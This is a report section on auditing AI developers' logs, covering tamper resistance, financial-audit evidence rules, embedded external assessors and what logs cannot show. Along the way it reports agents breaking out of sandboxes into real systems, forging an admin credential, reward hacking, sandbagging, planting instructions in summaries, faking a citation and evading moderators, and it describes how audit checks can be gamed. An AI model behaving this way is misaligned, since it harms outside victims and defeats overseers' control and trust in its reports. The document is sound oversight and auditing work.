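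Developers can test how well their logs resist tampering. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models attack its containment by trying to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. The models could also try to change one planted entry in a transcript store.

AI agents also read logs, because there are often too many for people to read. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, which they described as much less reliable than human researchers and as having much worse judgement. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An agent auditing a transcript might also follow text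 in it that looks like an instruction. People should check a random sample of an agent's findings against the original records, including transcripts in which it found nothing.

### When an outsider can rely on the records

A developer's own auditors can ask for access to the scheduler or try to delete a dummy record, but an outsider often receives only an export of the logs and has to decide how far to rely on it. Financial auditing has the most developed rules for making this decision.

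*AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, treats evidence as more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company or if the auditor obtains it directly. When auditors use information that the company produced, they have to test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them, and judge whether it is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. Run records are company-produced information, so an auditor of a model developer could test their accuracy by recomputing digests and their completeness by reconciling the tracker with the scheduler.

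The PCAOB amended its standards in 2024 to address technology-assisted analysis, which covers programs like the five tests. The changes apply to audits of financial years that begin on or after December 15, 2025. Under the amended standards, when a company gives its auditor electronic information that it received from someone else, the auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it. The auditor must then test whether the company changed the information, or test the controls over its handling. For example, the cloud provider that issues the computing bill is independent of the developer, but the developer could edit a downloaded spreadsheet of charges before forwarding it. An auditor can avoid this problem by getting the bill directly from the provider.

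The amendments also cover items that an auditor's program flags for investigation. The auditor has to consider whether these items point to a weak control or an unidentified risk, and can't simply clear them one by one. The search for the root cause of version 13's release is one such inquiry.

These rules bind auditors of financial statements, but no comparable standard exists for those who assess AI developers, though there are proposals. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes four AI Assurance Levels proposed in 2026 by Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, and more than 30 other researchers and governance experts. Level 1 roughly matches current practice, in which outsiders do limited tests with restricted access to models. Level 4 is meant to be strong enough for treaties between states, with continuous verification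 that holds up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

How much log protection an audit needs depends on its level. At Level 1, the assessor mostly has to trust the developer's records and need only say so. An assessor who allows for deception can't accept any log that the developer alone could have rewritten. That assessor would need digests to reach an outside party as the work happened, and computing records to come from someone other than the developer.

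Access has so far been closer to the lower end. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could query the model and read its raw chain of thought. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire, but such answers are the weakest kind of evidence in the PCAOB's ranking. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR researchers and one from another organisation worked on site for six days, extended from an initial two.

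Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of the finished model could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also noted that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, for example whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. That is an argument for letting outsiders see process records as well as models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access".

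On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can receive model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and records from monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is far more than METR had in June. The terms vary:

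| Assessor | What it examines | Main records | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control | Results of training runs, with rewards and available reasoning | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, episodes and monitoring records from that run | One run at first |
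| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Selected evaluations, many old transcripts, safety case documents | Six weeks; no publication on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with six people. OpenAI may withhold data from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, as UA.News reports, but has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no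 payment for the pilot, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its unredacted findings.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This matters particularly for an audit of sign-offs, because a chat message may be the only record of a decision that never reached the ticketing system. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

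A larger gap is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, noted this while welcoming the assessments. Some of the records would allow such checks. For instance, METR could search the monitoring records for the largest run for periods in which the monitor recorded nothing. But checking whether every promoted model had a review requires the registry, the approvals and the scheduler for the whole company, so an assessor with records from a single run can't do it.

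Protected records would also help Apollo work within a restriction on what it can publish. According to the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so publicly. If an engineer mentions that a team skipped a review, Apollo could establish this independently from a registry entry and a scheduler log with no matching job.

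An assessor who can see only part of an archive can use a Merkle tree to stop the developer from choosing which part. The developer first sends the root and the number of transcripts. The assessor then draws 100 positions at random, and the developer supplies those transcripts with their proofs. For an archive of a million transcripts, the 100 proofs total about 64 kilobytes. The developer can't substitute a different transcript, because it wouldn't match the root, but can still withhold some. If the developer withholds three for security reasons and the other 97 are clean, the assessor should report that between 0% and 3% of the sample was faulty.

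Findings need protection as well as logs. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit. An assessor can have each finding timestamped on the day it is made, so that the committee or a court can later compare the original wording with the published version.

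### What the law asks for

Few laws yet require anyone to keep or audit training pipeline records, but Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. Auditors can test whether controls operated effectively over a year only if trustworthy records exist for that year, so a developer has to protect its logs from the start of the year, before the auditor arrives.

The logging duties in the European Union's AI Act cover the operation of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify dangerous situations and monitor how the systems work in use. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties don't extend to run records or registry histories from training. The closest requirement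 is that the technical documentation for high-risk systems include test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Developers of general-purpose models must document their training process, but this duty calls for a description of the process rather than a log of what happened.

Litigation may do more to preserve records than either law. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over incidents that the state's attorney general called a loss of control. American courts generally expect a company to keep relevant records once it can foresee a lawsuit, and can penalise it for losing them. Federal courts also let a party authenticate a copy of electronic data with a written certificate from a qualified person, who can use matching digests to show that the copy is identical to the original. The other side can still argue that the original data is false.

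## What the logs cannot show

A court can accept that a log is authentic and still learn very little from it about whether a model was safe. Even an unaltered log records only part of a developer's work, and only as names, numbers and times. An auditor can miss work that left no entry, misread what a score or an approval means, or misjudge whether a threshold made sense. Sometimes nobody has read an accurate entry, or staff have learned to produce entries without doing the work.

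### Work that leaves no entry

Reconciling the tracker with the job scheduler and the computing bill can find untracked jobs on machines that the company pays for, but not work done elsewhere. If someone copies a checkpoint to a privately rented server and fine-tunes it there, all three sources omit the run, so comparing them reveals no discrepancy. The access log may include the download, but nothing after it. The logs also don't record spoken decisions. If a release manager agrees over lunch that an evaluation can wait, the auditor later finds the evaluation missing and can't tell whether it was postponed deliberately or overlooked.

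A developer's logs can lack records that outside suppliers hold. For example, a developer that tests its model in a partner's environment may keep a transcript of everything the model wrote, while the partner holds the network settings and traffic records. The auditor should get those directly from the partner.

Other people's records sometimes cover activity that a developer hasn't disclosed. Fortune (2026) describes research by Nightingale on OpenAI agents that left pages on DseWiki, a German wiki. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers inferred that employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. An auditor inside OpenAI could check that inference against the company's records for those days.

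An auditor looking for unrecorded work also has to talk to people. METR's proposed method for investigating incidents combines transcripts with staff interviews and a study of the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Interviews can turn up an untracked run, but they can't prove that there were none, because the employees interviewed may not know about a run or may not be willing to mention it.

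### What a score shows about a model

Suppose every source confirms that a model gave harmful help on 4 of 200 test tasks. The auditor then knows how the model answered those tasks in that setup, but not whether a determined user could get more harmful help from it.

A model's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets at each task. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An evaluation with one attempt per task would record 10%. The test tasks may also have leaked into the training data. An auditor can check for this by having someone write new tasks of the same kind and comparing the model's scores on the old and new tasks.

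A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching. One way to check for sandbagging is to fine-tune a copy of the model to do well on the tasks. If a little training raises its success rate from 20% to 60%, the first score probably understated the model's ability, although the copy may have learned something new. If the rate hardly changes, that is mild evidence that the model was not sandbagging.

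A log can record a success without showing how the agent achieved it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes an OpenAI training task in which an agent had to recreate a program. The agent exploited a vulnerability to reach the original, copied the answer and received a positive reward. The reward entry was accurate, but an auditor would have had to read the transcript to learn that the agent had broken in.

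Results also depend on the software around the model. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. A good score in that setup would therefore have been poor evidence of how the same models behaved in OpenAI's research environments.

A model can also pass a rule that requires an outside evaluation before release without the log showing what the evaluation covered or how long the evaluator had. METR recently assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, and stated that its summary did not assess whether the model's behaviour follows its intended goals and limits. A registry field reading "external evaluation: complete" would leave out that caveat. According to NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five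 business days to evaluate Astra but got four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

Evaluation scores are still useful. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence on model safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. But people reached that conclusion by studying the models' behaviour, and a program that only checks whether an evaluation finished can't reach it.

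### What an approval shows about a reviewer

An approval entry proves that a person or program used an account to approve, but the account itself may be misleading. Sabin reports that on July 19, an OpenAI model in testing found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

If a person did click "approve", the access log gives a rough idea of how much they read. Suppose Lindqvist's account opened a 16,000-word evaluation report at 10:09 and approved the release at 10:15. At 240 words a minute, Lindqvist could have read about 1,440 words, or 9% of the report. The short interval is a reason to ask Lindqvist about the approval, but Lindqvist may have read a draft the day before. Leaving the page open for an hour would look better, but it wouldn't prove that Lindqvist read the report.

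Reviewers may also have read only a model-written summary of the results. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI found 27 task summaries into which an unreleased research model had inserted unrelated instructions. If reviewers work from model-written summaries, the auditor should compare a few of them with the full results.

The pattern of past decisions can also help. Suppose a developer's reviewers approved 180 requests in a row. If 5% of requests deserve rejection and reviewers catch every one, the chance of such a run is 0.95¹⁸⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. Either fewer than 5% of the requests deserved rejection, perhaps because an earlier gate had already rejected the incomplete ones, or reviewers approved some they should have rejected.

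To tell these apart, an auditor can send reviewers some packages with planted faults, such as a missing test suite or scores from another checkpoint, and block any release that would result. If reviewers reject 6 of 10, their true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the exercise needs repeating before anyone relies on the figure. An interview takes less work, and the auditor can use it to ask Lindqvist which result was the most worrying and why it was acceptable.

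People can investigate an alert and still misunderstand it. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the June 27 alert about the agents' message board and let the evaluation continue. They would have passed a test of whether they had investigated the alert and recorded a verdict.

### Whether the threshold was right

Suppose the developer's limit for harmful help is 3%. The model scored 2%, so it passed the gate. But with only 200 tasks, a model whose true rate is 4% will give six or fewer harmful answers, and pass, in about 31% of evaluations. The developer could reduce this risk by using more tasks, or by requiring the upper end of the margin of error to fall below the limit.

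A larger test still wouldn't show why the limit is 3%. If users make 100,000 requests a month for help with serious attacks, a 3% rate means 3,000 harmful answers. That could be tolerable if the answers repeat what is in textbooks, but intolerable if even three of them contain the missing step of a dangerous procedure. The log records the rate but not how much harm the answers could do. Stosz told NPR that it is hard to say at any given time whether evaluations are sufficient, and that the answer depends partly on how powerful a model is, what people use it for and who gets access.

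Logs can at least show when someone changed a limit. If a manager raises it to 5% the day after a model scores 4%, the automated tests will pass, but the auditor can find the change in the rule file's history and ask for the reasons. The best evidence for the limit is a written argument that predates the scores, together with the views of specialists who had no stake in the release. After release, records of misuse show whether the argument was right.

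### Records that nobody read

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that they had held records of serious incidents for weeks or months before discovering the incidents. Both found them by searching old records after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A partner company, Irregular, provided the environment. The prompt told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began to review transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and had identified all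 three incidents by the next day.

The transcripts had contained the evidence in plain words. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four, the model's reasoning text shows that it eventually recognised the system as real but carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

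These six runs were among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed. Reading 1,000 transcripts at random would have given about a 4% chance of finding any of the six, and a 50% chance would have required reading about 15,400. A query could have done much better, because "no internet access" is a definite condition and a program can list every connection from an evaluation machine to an outside address. A program that checked only the wording of the prompt would have passed every run. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the access paths beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped, and that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic doesn't explain how it searched the runs in July.

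The Medicare case took longer to come out. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | An internal OpenAI agent, researching medical spending, breaks into a Medicare statistics portal |
| August 12, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach, after a review of "billions" of runs |
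| September 10, 2:42 | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| September 11, 14:12 | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, begin to triage the email |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability |

The record of the breach went unnoticed for up to 54 days, and OpenAI took at least 29 more days to tell the agency. The email then went unread for a day and a half. OpenAI's outgoing mail would prove that it had notified the agency on September 10, but the prime minister's office didn't hear of the breach until nine days later.

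A single reading of a record may miss something. OpenAI said in an email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In a later statement, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Neither account explains the difference. A finding of "no evidence" depends on the quality of the search, so auditors should report what they searched for and over what period.

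This breach would also have been harder to catch with a query. The agent was supposed to look for published statistics online, so a list of its outside connections would have been full of legitimate ones. According to IT-Online, OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and supplies stored copies of web pages instead. A program can now check for violations, because any live connection from these environments breaks the rule.

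Searching old records is expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI is using its models to search about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, on around 7,000 dedicated chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The search goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and OpenAI has so far informed more than 100 organisations of incidents.

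A developer also can't count on the victims to notice an intrusion. The two companies that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation will also examine why the government's own systems missed the breach.

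Some readers will misjudge what they read. OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models resorting to unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called its AI analysis of the incident "very credulous", because the agents' reasoning often swayed it (The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*).

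An auditor can test part of this automatically by listing every run whose transcript no person or program has reviewed within, say, seven days. Each review entry should name the reviewer and what they were looking for, since a reviewer looking for cheating on scores may miss a break-in.

### Gaming the tests

Staff who know what a query checks for can create the matching log entries without doing the work those entries are supposed to record. For example, an engineer in a hurry could pass Test 1, which requires a complete evaluation, by limiting the model's answers to one word each. The model can't give much harmful help in one word, so the run finishes in seconds with 200 graded tasks and an excellent score. Adding a missing tag is even easier. If the nightly program checks for "safety_review = passed", someone can add the tag at 23:50, half a day after the release.

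A team can also repeat an evaluation until the model passes. If the limit is 3%, the true rate is 4% and the results are independent, the chance of passing is 31% on one try and about 67% within three. Each run is genuine and nobody has edited anything. The team may believe that the failed runs had a technical fault.

Models can also meet a documentation requirement without serving its purpose. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that an unreleased OpenAI agent found the names of some large lakes but couldn't provide the browser citation that the task required, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited the upload. A check that every answer had a citation would have passed this one. A developer that lets agents prepare evaluation records or approval packages should expect some agents to treat the audit's requirements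 in the same way.

Auditors can add counter-tests, though each has a way round it:

| Counter-test | What it can catch | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum run time | Evaluations too short to have done the work | A script can wait; honest refusals are short |
| Number and length of answers | Skipped tasks, one-word answers | Padding and repeated text |
| Count of all attempts | Repeating an evaluation until it passes | Failed runs that staff label as debugging |
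| Arrival time at a separate store | Tags and approvals added late | An entry made on time without any review |
| Spot re-run by the auditor | Invented scores, altered settings | Cost and random variation; a poor test stays poor |

Checking runs against a minimum time can produce false alarms. Suppose full answers average 1,500 tokens, and the server runs 20 tasks at once, producing 50 tokens a second for each. Then 200 tasks need at least 200 × 1,500 / (50 × 20) = 300 seconds, so a run of 40 seconds looks suspicious. But a model that refuses every request in 30 tokens would finish in six seconds, so a strict minimum would flag the best-behaved models. The auditor should calculate the minimum from the logged length of the answers, then read some of the short ones.

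A spot re-run is the strongest of these because it repeats the work. If the recorded result was 4 harmful answers in 200 and the auditor gets 16, the gap is about 2.8 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. If the auditor gets 9, chance could explain the difference, and a larger re-run is the next step. However, a small random sample of runs will usually miss a handful of faked evaluations among hundreds. Choosing runs that finished just before a deadline, or passed after several failures, should improve the odds of finding them.

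Keeping the counter-tests secret helps only until the first investigation reveals one of them. A more lasting remedy is to have a separate team run the evaluations with fixed settings and start them automatically when a checkpoint enters the registry. A hurried engineer would then have to do extra work to produce an empty evaluation.

### Do passed tests create false comfort?

A board that reads "all 27 automated tests passed" may conclude that the model is safe and stop asking about the rules that no program can test. Managers may also focus on what the tests measure. On this view, a developer with no automated audit is at least aware of how little it knows.

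Software companies already use similar services for ordinary security. Vanta and Drata, for example, connect to a customer's cloud accounts and staff directory, test the settings repeatedly and collect evidence for an outside auditor, whose report the customer can show to buyers. A program can confirm that every employee has a record of security training, but not that anybody learned from it. The customer also pays for the service and usually wants a clean report quickly. These are reasons to expect false comfort. A good measure of it would compare security breaches at customers of such services with breaches at similar companies that don't use them, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

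Nirujan and colleagues point out that a machine learning model's performance can decline when its incoming data change, even while processor and memory use stay normal. An operator who monitors only the hardware would miss the decline. Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations were similar, since the paperwork and the prompt both described the environment as sealed.

Defenders of automation reply that it frees auditors for questions of judgement. An auditor who doesn't have to match 400 approvals with 400 evaluations by hand can spend that time checking whether the evaluations were any good. The saving can be large, as it was for the company in the IIA's guide that cut its testing by 94%. But a company can also use the saved hours to shrink the audit team, so automation doesn't guarantee that auditors will ask better questions.

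Automated checks can also alert people to a problem sooner. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's evidence that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, which allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. The agency that runs the Medicare portal had waited 83 days after the breach for the email. Some of the improvement must come from a policy change, since OpenAI now notifies those affected before it fully understands an incident. This is also only one case, and the account comes from OpenAI.

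The disagreement would be fairly easy to study. A researcher could give two groups of board members the same release file with a serious flaw in the evaluation, add a page of passed tests to one group's copy, and count how many in each group find the flaw. Until someone runs that experiment, a developer can look at its own audit budget. The defenders' reply holds for that developer if the hours spent on evaluation quality, thresholds and reviewers' reasoning rose after automation, and the objection holds if those hours fell along with the other audit hours.

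### Which claims the logs support

The table assumes that the developer protects its logs and links them by digest. "Logs" means the tracker, registry, approval and access records.

| Claim | Support | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The registry promoted this digest on Friday at 11:00 | Logs alone | – |
| Each promoted digest in the registry has an earlier evaluation record with every task graded | Logs alone | – |
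| The account that approved the model did not train it | Logs alone | – |
| The evaluation actually ran | Logs and other evidence | Scheduler records, a spot re-run |
| No untracked training took place on the company's own machines | Logs and other evidence | Scheduler records, computing bills |
| The evaluation environment was sealed | Logs and other evidence | Network records, including the partner's |
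| The evaluation was a good test of the danger | Logs and other evidence | Fresh tasks, review by specialists |
| The model tried its best | Logs and other evidence, in part | Fine-tuning on the tasks, study of its behaviour |
| The reviewer understood the results | Logs and other evidence | An interview, planted faults |
| The threshold was reasonable | Logs and other evidence | The written argument for it, specialists' views, later misuse |
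| Nobody did relevant work outside every recorded system | Not supported | Interviews and outside reports can disprove it but not prove it |
| Staff will follow the process next year | Not supported | A new audit of that year |
| The model is safe | Not supported | A separate case about its abilities, behaviour and use |
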